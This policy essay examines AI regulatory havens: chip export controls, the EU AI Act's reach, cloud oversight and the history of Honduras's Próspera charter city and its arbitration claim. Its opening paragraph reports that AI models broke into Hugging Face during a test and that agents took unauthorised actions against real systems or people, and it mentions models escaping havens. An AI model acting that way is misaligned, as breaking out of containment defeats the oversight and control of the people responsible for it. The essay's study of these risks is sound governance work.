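Frontier models are much harder to contain. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that, during a test, two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action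 against real systems or people. These incidents happened without a haven, and a border would not have stopped the agents.

An accident might still lead to stricter rules. Bologa suggested that one widely reported failure could persuade other governments to use the AI Act as a template. Ritchie and colleagues mention the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which did lasting damage to public trust in nuclear power. An AI disaster in a haven could likewise turn voters against labs that had followed stricter rules elsewhere.

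One country can learn from another's weak rules, as the United States did with the sedative thalidomide. West Germany had almost no system for approving drugs when a company there began selling thalidomide in 1957. The drug caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies around the world. The United States avoided most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence. Congress then tightened the law in 1962. Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market while doctors abroad discovered what it did, but regulators might be unable to keep out a dangerous AI model if it escaped from a haven or a developer there released it for download.

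## What can other countries do about an AI haven?

Frances Kelsey of the FDA could keep thalidomide out of American pharmacies because the company selling it needed the agency's approval. Governments worried about an AI haven have similar leverage, since most AI companies want customers in rich countries. A few governments can also restrict a haven's supply of chips, give orders to cloud companies that operate there, or regulate their own citizens and investors abroad. These are all extraterritorial rules, which a government applies to companies outside its territory, usually because they sell into it or depend on something from it. Most of these rules have precedents in other industries, where results have varied widely.

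### Closing the market

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is. A lab in Patagonia that sold access to Europeans would have the same duties as a lab in Paris, and would normally also have to appoint a representative in the EU to deal with the authorities. The Act also covers some AI systems that run entirely abroad. If a bank in Madrid paid a firm in a haven to score loan applicants by AI, the firm would have to comply because the bank would use the results in the EU.

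If the lab ignored its duties, the European Commission could take its model off the market. The Commission could also fine the lab, but it might struggle to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial-recognition database from photographs it found online, including some of Europeans. Privacy regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview says European law doesn't apply to it, and it had not paid by late 2025.

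Removing a product from the market can also be hard. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek claimed that it did not operate in Italy. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download DeepSeek's open models and run them on another company's computers. Restricting market access is therefore much more effective against a lab that sells subscriptions to European businesses than against one that gives its models away.

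### How ports deal with flags of convenience

Shipping has had regulatory havens for a century. Owners can register ships in countries they have no other connection to, often for lower taxes and lighter rules. This is called sailing under a "flag of convenience". In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports to a common standard. Most European coastal states and Canada now belong to it.

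The inspectors apply international safety rules even to ships from countries that never accepted them. They can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and ban repeat offenders from every port in the region. They also publish white, grey and black lists that group flags by their ships' records. Ships from white-listed countries face fewer inspections, so a registry can attract owners by being stricter.

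About 9.5% of inspections ended in detention in 2000, compared with 3.8% in 2023. Liberia is now on the white list. The inspections probably contributed to these improvements, but international rules also became stricter, and owners scrapped many old ships. In 2011 inspectors began to concentrate on risky ships, which makes the later figures harder to compare with the earlier ones.

Inspecting an AI system is harder than checking a ship for rust, because the inspector has to find dangers that the developer itself may have missed. Port inspections also cover only ships that come into port, and many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions avoid European ports altogether.

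### Models that never reach the market

An AI lab can similarly keep its most dangerous model off the European market. The AI Act doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on sale. Its preamble also leaves out models that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights aren't affected. A lab in a haven could therefore use a powerful model to design its successor, and European officials would have no power to inspect the model. If the model escaped or a thief copied it, people in Europe could still suffer.

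A government with authority over the lab itself can go further. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Few other governments could demand this from a lab in a haven.

Military AI is another gap. Schwab and colleagues note that the AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and that other countries often make similar exceptions. The rules for these systems are frequently unpublished. Market rules would have little effect on a haven whose main customer was its own army.

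### Cutting off the chips

A lab needs chips to train a model, even if it has no European customers. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. The United States also claims the power to require licenses for sales of many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can stop a sale between two foreign companies.

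In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, extended this control from chips to their use over the internet. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Without such a rule, a Chinese lab could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import.

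Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Splitting the chips among several sites doesn't avoid the limit, because linked data centres count as one. An operator also needs a licence if it takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

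A Chinese company also cannot avoid the separate licence requirement for buying chips by registering a subsidiary in a haven. The requirement depends on where the parent company has its headquarters, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling, but exempts American companies there if the seller reports the sale. It treats the places that want to become AI havens very differently:

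| Where the chips would go | Does the seller generally need an American licence? |
|---|---|
| Argentina or El Salvador | No |
| The same places, to serve a large Chinese customer | Yes |
| Malaysia or Brazil, for an American company | No, but the seller must report the sale |
| Malaysia or Brazil, for a local company | Yes |
| Oman | Yes |
| The UAE, for an approved company | No |

An American lab could therefore fill a data centre in Patagonia with the best chips available without any export official asking how it tested its models.

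Smugglers also evade export controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The controls have made it more expensive and difficult for Chinese labs to obtain chips, but China still has some of the world's best models.

### The terms of the Gulf deals

The United States has attached conditions to chip sales in the Gulf. In November 2025 it allowed G42, an AI company in the UAE, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Commerce Department, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*), and the department promised to monitor compliance (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026)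 recommended publishing the requirements so that other buyers in the region would know what to expect.

In July 2026 the US relaxed its export controls on the UAE so that the Emirati government, G42, G42's subsidiary Core42 and several American companies no longer need licences for AI chips, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply for new approval, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule doesn't define "become U.S. companies", and expects the rule to become a template for other Gulf states.

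The government justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its investment in the United States and its efforts to protect American technology, but did not mention how Emirati labs test their models. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received in return. A government that gives up its control over chips to reward an ally has less to offer later in exchange for safety commitments.

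Washington has also bargained with China over its export rules. In November 2025 it agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted ones. In exchange, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China suspended its new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. Washington could likewise give up a safety condition in an export licence as part of a future trade deal.

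### Turning a chip licence into a safety rule

Officials write chip export rules to protect national security. They check who will use the chips and whether an enemy's military could benefit, but not whether a friendly company is careless about safety. A lab that skipped every safety test could pass the current checks if it had no ties to China.

Export licences can carry detailed conditions. In January 2026, the United States set terms for certain chip sales to China that require buyers to screen their customers. The terms, published in the Federal Register, also require an outside laboratory to test every shipment and the applicant to list remote users from China and several other countries. The laboratory tests measure how powerful the chips are and don't assess the safety of models trained on them.

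A safety licence could take its terms from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which proposes that developers assess each model for dangerous capabilities, open it to examination by outside experts, base the decision to release it on the risk, and reassess it as new information appears. A data-centre operator could promise to refuse any very large training run unless the developer had met these standards. If it broke the promise, it would lose access to newer chips, but its existing chips would keep working, so the threat would be strongest while the data centre was still growing.

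American law lets the government restrict exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. Officials could argue that an unsafe model threatens national security wherever it was built, but they would have a firmer legal basis if Congress added AI safety as a reason for restricting exports. They would also need staff who could both trace shipments and evaluate AI safety tests.

### Cloud companies as inspectors

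Most labs rent their chips, so the company that owns the data centre can see some of what they do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that these companies should protect models from theft, keep records of heavy users, verify customers' identities and activities, and cut off customers that break the rules.

A cloud company can already tell from billing records and basic technical data how much computing power a customer uses, and probably whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one. But it can't tell what data went into the model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test unless it can see the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope new technology will eventually let labs prove these things without revealing their secrets.

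A developer could try to hide a large training run by splitting it among cloud companies. If those companies had to report only runs above a certain size, and a lab used five of them, each might see a fifth of the work and report nothing. The regulator would have to combine their records or use something like the American rule on linked data centres. A lab that owned its data centres would have to report its own training runs, which Heim and colleagues would also require.

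Governments have made banks do similar work for decades, requiring them to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. Yet the United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. Cloud oversight should be easier, because very few customers can afford to train a frontier model and each needs an enormous number of chips. But missing a single customer could cause a disaster, so a small error rate matters more than it does in banking.

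In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. The department never completed the rules, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule revives part of this idea by requiring data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but only to find links to China and the other embargoed countries.

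Because American companies own most of the world's AI compute, the US government could give cloud companies instructions that would still apply when they operated in a haven. Other governments would have less influence. Heim and colleagues warn that unless many countries take part, AI work could move to places with weaker oversight.

### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators enforced them. It would not certify individual labs. Members would refuse to import goods that contained AI from an uncertified country or were made using it at any stage, and could also refuse to sell chips to that country. A haven would therefore risk losing trade far beyond its AI industry.

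Aviation has a similar system. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges whether other countries supervise their airlines properly. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. Penalizing a country's companies can thus push the country to improve its regulator, at least when its most important foreign market imposes the penalty.

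Trade penalties also helped the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Its members stopped trading with countries that had not joined, first in the banned chemicals and later in products that contained them. Every country eventually joined. But in 1993 the members decided that banning trade in products made with the chemicals but not containing them was not feasible, because customs officers had no practical way to identify such products.

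Goods made with uncertified AI would raise the same problem, because a car whose engineers used a model from a haven looks like any other car. Members could more easily block direct sales of AI services and chips, but the threat of a wider trade ban would probably depend on companies reporting their own suppliers honestly. Bringing the main AI powers into the system is the harder political problem, because a certificate matters little if the largest producer of AI doesn't need one.

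### Lessons from the global minimum tax

Governments have already tried to limit how far zones can undercut each other on tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with at least €750 million in yearly revenue. If a zone taxes $100 million of profit at 5%, the parent company's country can collect the missing $10 million. The company then gains nothing from the low rate, so the zone's government does better to charge 15% and keep the $10 million itself.

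The UAE, Bahrain and Vietnam have introduced taxes of their own for this purpose, which makes tax holidays in their zones less valuable to the largest companies. Some governments have looked for other ways to pay investors. Vietnam, for example, set up a fund that gives cash to high-tech companies. Argentina's Súper RIGI would cut its tax rate to 15%, the international minimum.

Exemptions weakened the agreement from the start. A company can exclude profit equal to a percentage of its staff costs and of the value of its buildings and equipment. In 2026 the percentage for buildings and equipment is 7.4%. If the $100 million of profit came from a data centre worth $1 billion, $74 million would be exempt, and the extra tax would be $2.6 million instead of $10 million. The exemption is meant to protect real investment from a rule aimed at profits shifted on paper, but it also lets zones keep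 competing on tax for data centres.

In January 2026, other countries agreed to a larger exemption, which frees groups with an American parent from most of the minimum tax. They did so after American lawmakers drafted a retaliatory tax against countries that applied the minimum to American companies. Zones can still charge these groups 15% themselves, but if they don't, other governments generally won't collect the difference, except for the United States, which has its own, somewhat lower minimum tax on foreign profits. Most frontier labs are American, so the exemption covers the companies an AI haven would most like to attract.

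The tax still partly succeeded by giving low-tax countries their own reason to charge more. It would be difficult to design an AI rule with that effect, because another government can collect the uncollected tax years later, but running a skipped safety test after an accident is too late to prevent it.

### Companies, citizens and investors

A home state can regulate its own people even when they work abroad. In 1977 the United States banned American companies from bribing foreign officials. The companies complained for two decades that foreign rivals could still pay bribes, until other rich countries signed a treaty with similar bans in 1997. Some fines under the American law have been very large. But in February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement because he thought it put American companies at a disadvantage. His government resumed it that June with narrower aims.

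A country's rules on its own citizens can work quickly when a project abroad depends on a few experts. In October 2022 the United States required Americans to obtain a licence before helping China make advanced chips. Within days, foreign equipment suppliers told their American staff to stop serving Chinese factories. A similar rule could stop American researchers from training frontier models in a haven, but it would restrict scientists who had done nothing dangerous, and researchers of other nationalities could replace the Americans.

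Governments can also restrict investment. Since January 2025, the United States has banned its investors from funding some of the most capable AI models developed by Chinese companies. The size of the training run is one of the tests for whether a model is covered. Extending the ban to a haven would hurt a new lab more than one with large revenues. Like the chip rules, the ban currently applies to a rival state and not to friendly countries with weak safety laws.

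The US government has reduced its control over labs that might leave in one respect. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule abolished an export category for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The government had never enforced that control. A lab planning to take its weights abroad no longer faces a general licence requirement specific to weights, but the government could still invoke export law against a particular model, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

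### When the haven is a powerful state

All these measures are easiest to use against a small country that needs foreign customers and equipment. If the United States became the haven, it could keep its labs supplied with chips and punish countries that restricted the labs' products. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, even though large American technology companies would have paid most of the tax. A country considering a ban on an American AI model would have to expect similar pressure.

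The EU would be in a stronger position than Canada because it has a large market and because ASML, which makes chip-making machines, is Dutch. But a fight over those machines would also damage European companies, and the United States could respond by withholding AI services that they had come to rely on. China would also be hard to pressure, since it has a huge home market and makes its own AI chips.

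China could also supply other havens. Huawei is its leading chip designer, and a country that the United States had cut off might accept Huawei's slower chips to be free of American conditions. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for China. Its output may be higher now, but China's own labs would still compete for the chips. The Commerce Department warned in 2025 that companies using Huawei's most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American law.

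More efficient training would weaken chip controls even if nobody found another supplier. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 64,000 chips to train today would take the equivalent of 1,000 four years from now. Chip controls could still slow a lab trying to match the newest models, which keep growing, but they would do much less to stop it from reproducing an older model that was already dangerous. Governments could lower their thresholds to catch smaller training runs, but they would then have to supervise many more companies and universities, most of them doing ordinary work.

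## What happened to the charter cities of Honduras?

A haven also needs lasting support from its own government, and Honduras is the fullest test of this. It set up a charter-city regime twice, in 2011 and 2013, and its Supreme Court struck down both. Investors in the second regime are now demanding compensation from the state. Their best-known zone, Próspera, still operates on the Caribbean island of Roatán, although Honduran law no longer recognises it.

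### The first attempt

Porfirio Lobo became president in January 2010, seven months after the army removed an elected president, Manuel Zelaya. Lobo's government wanted foreign investment and invited Romer to advise it on charter cities. In 2011 Congress amended the constitution and passed a law to allow "special development regions" that would largely have their own laws and administration.

Romer expected to lead a commission that would keep the project open to scrutiny. He left in September 2012, after the government signed an agreement with a private developer without consulting the commission.

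Opponents meanwhile collected signatures and filed more than 50 constitutional challenges. A lawyers' association accused Lobo, 126 deputies and the president of Congress of treason, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an account openly hostile to the zones. In October 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the regions violated the constitution's principles on sovereignty and the form of government. Four of the five judges in its constitutional chamber had already taken that view.

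Two months later Congress dismissed those four judges. The fifth, who had voted to uphold the regions, kept his seat. Congress justified the dismissals by citing a different ruling, in which the same judges had rejected a law for vetting police officers. In 2023 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Congress had acted arbitrarily. Whatever its motive, Congress approved the second regime a few weeks after removing most of the chamber that had rejected the first.

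### The ZEDE regime

In January 2013 Congress amended the constitution again, this time to allow zones for employment and economic development, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. A detailed law followed in September. A ZEDE could write its own regulations, set its own taxes and run its own police. National law still applied to sovereignty, the application of justice, defence, foreign relations, elections and identity documents.

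The president appointed the members of a committee called CAMP, which approved each zone. A technical secretary then governed the zone on the state's behalf. In May 2014 the Supreme Court, with new judges in the constitutional chamber, upheld the regime against a lawyer's challenge.

Juan Orlando Hernández, who had led Congress during the dismissals, was by then president and promoted the zones abroad, including at the United Nations. An American court later sentenced him to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. His role made it easier for opponents to present the zones as the work of a corrupt government, whatever their merits.

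### How Próspera started

Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born American entrepreneur, founded Honduras Próspera in 2017. In its main submission in the compensation case, the *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the company says Honduran officials approached Brimen in 2016 and spent months persuading him to invest.

On 29 December 2017 the company applied to create a zone on Roatán, and CAMP certified it the same day, according to ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025). ICSID is the World Bank's centre for investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor claims compensation from a state before an international tribunal. When it applied, the company had secured rights to buy 188 acres beside the village of Crawfish Rock and was negotiating for 350 more. It later expanded the zone to the port of La Ceiba on the mainland.

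Próspera's charter offered low taxes, a bill of rights and a private arbitration centre to settle most disputes. More unusually, it let businesses in regulated industries, such as medicine or finance, choose the rules of one of several dozen countries, propose their own, or rely on common-law liability. These businesses also had to carry insurance. The idea was that a careless company would face lawsuits and higher premiums, so officials would not need to approve everything in advance.

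Honduras Próspera planned to earn money by selling land and charging residents for government services. The company also appointed four of the nine members of Próspera's council. Because decisions needed a two-thirds majority, those four could block any decision.

Two other zones opened under the same law. Ciudad Morazán was a settlement for workers near the industrial city of San Pedro Sula, and Orquídea grew crops for export in the south.

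### What the state had promised

Investors believed that several layers of law protected them from a hostile government. The constitution allowed the zones, and changing it required a two-thirds majority of Congress in two successive sessions. The ZEDE law also contained a stability guarantee, a promise that an investor's rules would not worsen for a set number of years. Even if Congress repealed the law, it would stay in force for existing investors for at least ten years.

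Honduras Próspera, an American company, bases its claim to 50 years of protection on a treaty with Kuwait, in which Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors 50 years of legal stability in the zones. The ZEDE law and the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA-DR) both contain "most favoured nation" clauses, which entitle investors to treatment as good as that given to investors from other countries. The company argues that these clauses entitle it to the same 50 years. Tribunals in other cases have disagreed about how far an investor can claim protections from a treaty its own country never signed.

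Finally, in March 2021 the company signed a stability contract with Próspera's technical secretary. They amended it that November, ten days before a national election in which the opposition was expected to make the zones an issue. The contract lasts until January 2064 or ten years after a repeal of the ZEDE law, whichever comes first. Since the repeal came in April 2022, the contract itself protects the company only until April 2032, and protection from then until 2064 depends on the Kuwaiti treaty.

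| Protection | What it offered | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional articles | Removal only by two votes of two-thirds | Congress held one vote; the Supreme Court then annulled them |
| Survival clause in the ZEDE law | At least ten more years after repeal | The government would not say whether it applied; the court annulled the whole law |
| Treaty with Kuwait | 50 years, if other investors can rely on it | For the tribunal to decide |
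| Contract of March 2021 | Until 2064, or ten years after repeal | Honduras says it is not bound |
| CAFTA-DR | Fair treatment, and compensation for expropriation | The basis of the main claims |

Two of the five, the constitutional articles and the survival clause, were Honduran law, so a Honduran court could remove them together.

### Repeal and annulment

Xiomara Castro, Zelaya's wife, won the November 2021 election after promising to abolish the zones. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to do so. Even the National Party, which had created the zones, supported the repeal.

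Congress passed two decrees. One repealed the ZEDE law immediately. The other would have removed the zones from the constitution, but it needed a second vote in the next session and never took effect. For more than two years, the constitution therefore still allowed zones, but no law governed them. Honduras Próspera says it repeatedly asked whether the state would honour its stability guarantee and did not get a clear answer.

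The courts settled the matter under Honduran law. The rector of the national university challenged the regime in July 2021. In February 2024 the constitutional chamber agreed with him, but not unanimously, so the case went to the full Supreme Court. On 20 September 2024 a majority of the full court ruled that the ZEDE law and the constitutional articles behind it were invalid.

A court can find part of a constitution unconstitutional if other parts are unamendable. The court held that the zones violated unamendable articles of the Honduran constitution on subjects including territory, the justice system and economic planning (Sarmiento 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*). It also made the ruling retroactive, so the regime had never been legally valid. This undermined the survival clause more than the repeal had, because a promise to keep a law in force for ten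 years is worth little if the law was void when the state made the promise.

The company calls the ruling deeply flawed and says Castro's government had packed the court. It points out that the judges called the ruling's retroactive effect unprecedented in Honduras. Opponents of the zones can reply that the earlier ruling in the zones' favour came only after Congress had dismissed four judges. Neither ruling is strong evidence of what an independent Honduran court would have decided.

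### What Próspera attracted

Honduras Próspera says it had raised over $166 million by October 2025. It also says it was on course to invest $500 million by 2025 and expected $5 billion of investment in its port at La Ceiba over ten years, but these two figures are forecasts. The $166 million, raised over about eight years, is substantial for Roatán but modest for Honduras, which usually receives around $1 billion of foreign investment a year.

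Its backers came largely from Silicon Valley. Tercera Información names funds led by the investor Peter Thiel and by Sam Altman of OpenAI. The investment arm of Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, bought a stake in January 2025, nearly three years after the repeal.

According to press reports, Próspera had about 200 registered businesses and around 2,000 residents. Most of the residents were "e-residents", who could register a company there without living on the island. Próspera built some property, including a 14-storey apartment tower, but remained far from being a city.

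Experimental medicine is the clearest case of companies coming for lighter rules. Minicircle, an American start-up, offered a gene therapy at Próspera for about $25,000. The treatment is meant to make the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth, and the company hoped it would slow ageing. The Food and Drug Administration had not approved it for sale in the United States. Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for trying to avoid ageing, was a customer. In early 2024 hundreds of people interested in living longer gathered in Próspera for Vitalia, a two-month event.

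Supporters argue that adults should be free to accept risks that a cautious regulator would forbid, and that this freedom gets new treatments to patients faster. Critics answer that people who pay to join an experiment may not understand how little evidence supports the treatment, and that small groups of travelling patients are hard to follow up. Too few people have had these treatments to show which side is right about safety.

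Próspera provides better evidence about substantive rules than most zones do, since low taxes alone would not explain why a company took a gene therapy to Roatán. But it attracted small companies that could not yet sell their treatments at home, and patients could fly to the island, where American rules on treatment did not apply. A company that wanted to sell AI services to people in the United States could not avoid American rules so easily.

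### Life after repeal

Próspera did not close when its law disappeared. The company complains of continual interference but says the state has stopped short of forcing it to cease operating. According to the claims recorded by ICSID, the obstruction was mostly administrative:

- The tax authority did not process applications for tax numbers from companies registered in Próspera.
- The commercial registry would not record company minutes that mentioned transactions in the zone.
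- Some customs officials refused to recognise Próspera's separate customs authority.

None of this would necessarily stop a clinic from treating foreign visitors, but a company that had to import expensive equipment or borrow from a Honduran bank would find it much harder to operate. The company behind Próspera also says the repeal made it harder to raise money and attract businesses. Próspera's survival doesn't show that a legal guarantee is unnecessary, because the zone might have grown much faster with one.

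*Próspera* (June 2026), a report by Chile's El Mostrador, described the zone as still consolidating its hold on territory on Roatán despite the court's ruling.

### Did Hondurans consent?

Investors see the repeal as a broken bargain. The state changed its constitution, invited foreigners to build projects that would take decades, and promised in several documents not to change the terms. A new government then cancelled the scheme and left people who had already spent their money without a clear legal position. If Honduras can do that, the next investor will demand a higher return or go elsewhere, and poorer Hondurans will lose most because fewer jobs will be created.

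The company also says the zone was good for its neighbours. It reports thousands of jobs and says 40% of Crawfish Rock depends on Próspera, which provided running water, English lessons and school transport. By law, 90% of the workers in the zone had to be Honduran. The company's submission relies largely on its own figures and on testimonials it collected, so the evidence doesn't show how many residents disagreed.

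Many Hondurans opposed the charter cities, known as ZEDEs. Villagers feared losing their land because the ZEDE law let the state expropriate property for a zone. Próspera promised never to ask for this, but residents could not be sure that a later owner would keep the promise. Roatán held no referendum before Próspera opened there, because the law required one only in more densely populated areas. In 2021, dozens of Honduran municipalities declared themselves free of ZEDEs.

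Opponents' deeper objection is that a discredited government had no right to hand control of courts, taxes and police to a foreign company for 50 years. They also believe its successors were free to take that control back. The people of Crawfish Rock lived there before the charter city, so the advocates' argument that people consent by moving in applies only to newcomers.

Honduras Próspera argues that the zones were never a popular grievance, citing a poll in which only 3% of Castro's voters gave opposition to them as a main reason for their vote. But voters could have disliked the zones and cared more about jobs or corruption. The unanimous vote in Congress suggests that few politicians thought the zones were worth defending.

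### The claim for compensation

Honduras Próspera and two affiliated companies filed their case at ICSID in December 2022, seeking almost $10.8 billion, about a third of Honduras's yearly output at the time. They argue that Honduras treated them unfairly and broke its promises of stability, and that it expropriated their investment if it now denies their rights. They ask the tribunal to order the state to restore those rights, or to award them money if the state refuses.

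The claim has since shrunk to $1.6 billion, according to reports in April 2026, though El Mostrador still gave the higher figure two months later. The company's October 2025 submission may help explain the difference. In it, the company values the business plan at $10.6 billion on average, but calculates damages separately by comparing what the investments would have been worth without the state's actions with what they are worth now. Damages estimates also normally allow for the chance that such an ambitious plan would have failed anyway.

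Even the smaller sum is nearly ten times what the company had raised, and equals about $150 for every person in Honduras. Investors can claim lost future profits as well as money spent, so the outcome depends heavily on how much a half-built city would have earned over decades.

Castro's government tried to end its exposure to such claims by leaving ICSID. It gave notice in February 2024, and the exit took effect on 25 August. Supporters of the exit, including 85 economists who signed an open letter, thought the system let companies punish voters for changing their minds. But a country that leaves is still bound by any consent to arbitration it has already given, so the case continued.

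Honduras then argued that the companies should have gone to its own courts first. It relied on a sentence that legislators had inserted between the last article and the signatures of the 1988 decree approving the ICSID treaty. The tribunal rejected this objection in February 2025. It accepted that the sentence was a valid condition, but found that CAFTA-DR had overridden it for American investors. CAFTA-DR requires investors to give up their right to sue in local courts before they start an arbitration, so Honduras could not also require them to finish lawsuits there first.

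The tribunal added that a local lawsuit would have been futile in any case, because the Supreme Court had already upheld the repeal and annulled the zones. The court's ruling thus helped Próspera's owners in their case against Honduras.

In March 2026 the tribunal refused to hear Honduras's remaining objections first, separately from the rest of the case. It has yet to decide whether the contract of March 2021 binds the state, or whether Honduras owes anything. The technical secretary who signed the contract was a state official under the ZEDE law, but the Supreme Court has since ruled that law void from the beginning. Under international law, a state generally can't use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. But investors had reason to know from the 2012 ruling that Honduran judges might reject such zones, and a tribunal could take that into account when it decides what the investors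 were entitled to expect.

### Honduras under Asfura

Nasry Asfura of the National Party took office as president in January 2026. Investors had reason to hope he would revive his party's zones. He has been friendlier to investors in general but has not restored the ZEDEs.

His government ratified the ICSID treaty again in July, according to ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026). Membership took effect on 16 August, almost two years after Honduras left. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) reported that the government hopes membership will attract foreign investment, and that the head of the central bank said it would provide clear rules. Rejoining makes it easier for investors to bring new claims against Honduras, but it gives Próspera no status in Honduran law.

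A dispute in September showed that the change of president had settled little. Próspera announced that it had appointed a "civil prosecutor". On 18 September Gabriela Castellanos, who directs the anti-corruption council, proposed talks between the state and the zones about what the court's ruling allowed. Dagoberto Aspra, the state's chief lawyer, was considering legal action but said an understanding was still possible, according to Sarmiento.

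By 21 September Aspra had filed a criminal complaint. Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, reports that it accuses the new prosecutor, Alberto Hernández Franks, and Próspera's technical secretary, Jorge Colindres, of treason and usurping public functions. Aspra argues that nobody can validly hold office under the regime because the Supreme Court annulled it from its origin. Congress elects the state's chief lawyer, so the complaint does not necessarily reflect Asfura's policy. The arbitrators were due to visit Roatán and La Ceiba the following month to inspect what the companies had built.

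A few days later, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) described the zones as still legally void. The reports that month all rely on the 2024 judgment and mention no new ruling.

It is unclear whether Congress will write a replacement, but opponents are already preparing for one. In July a company called New Land promoted a "Ciudad Blanca Tech Park" in La Mosquitia, a remote region in the east. Indigenous leaders complained that the company had not consulted their communities and compared the project to Próspera, according to Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026). In October Tercera Información ran a headline saying that the campaign to privatise whole areas of the country was back.

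The Supreme Court has now ruled against two charter-city laws under the constitution's entrenched articles, and a third would have to satisfy the same constitution. Congress could avoid that problem by offering an ordinary zone with tax relief and quick permits, which Honduras has had since the 1970s, but such a zone could not write its own safety rules.

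## Do zones survive a change of government?

Honduras repealed its charter-city law three months after a new president took office. Other zones have lasted for decades under many governments, though often on different terms. Governments have repeatedly kept a zone's name, land and administrators while cancelling the tax breaks or laws that made it special. So the number of zones still open is a poor guide to how often governments keep their promises to investors.

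### Counting failed zones

There seems to be no published cross-country count of zones that governments abolished, cut back or left empty. UNCTAD counted zones that were established in law, so its total includes 474 still under development and omits any that had already closed. The World Bank's *Global Special Economic Zones*, a dataset on how governments run them, covers only 586 of an estimated 3,500 to 4,000 zones.

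Figures from single countries suggest that closed and empty zones are common:

- China had cancelled more than 4,800 of its 6,866 development zones by August 2004, according to Cao (2004), in *China cancels 4,800 development zones*. Inspectors found that 70% of the 6,866 had taken land illegally or lay unused.
- India had 373 zones in 2019, but only 231 were operating.
- Cambodia had 54 zones around 2021, of which 26 were operating, according to Open Development Cambodia.
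- Russia abolished 11 zones between 2010 and 2017, while creating many more.
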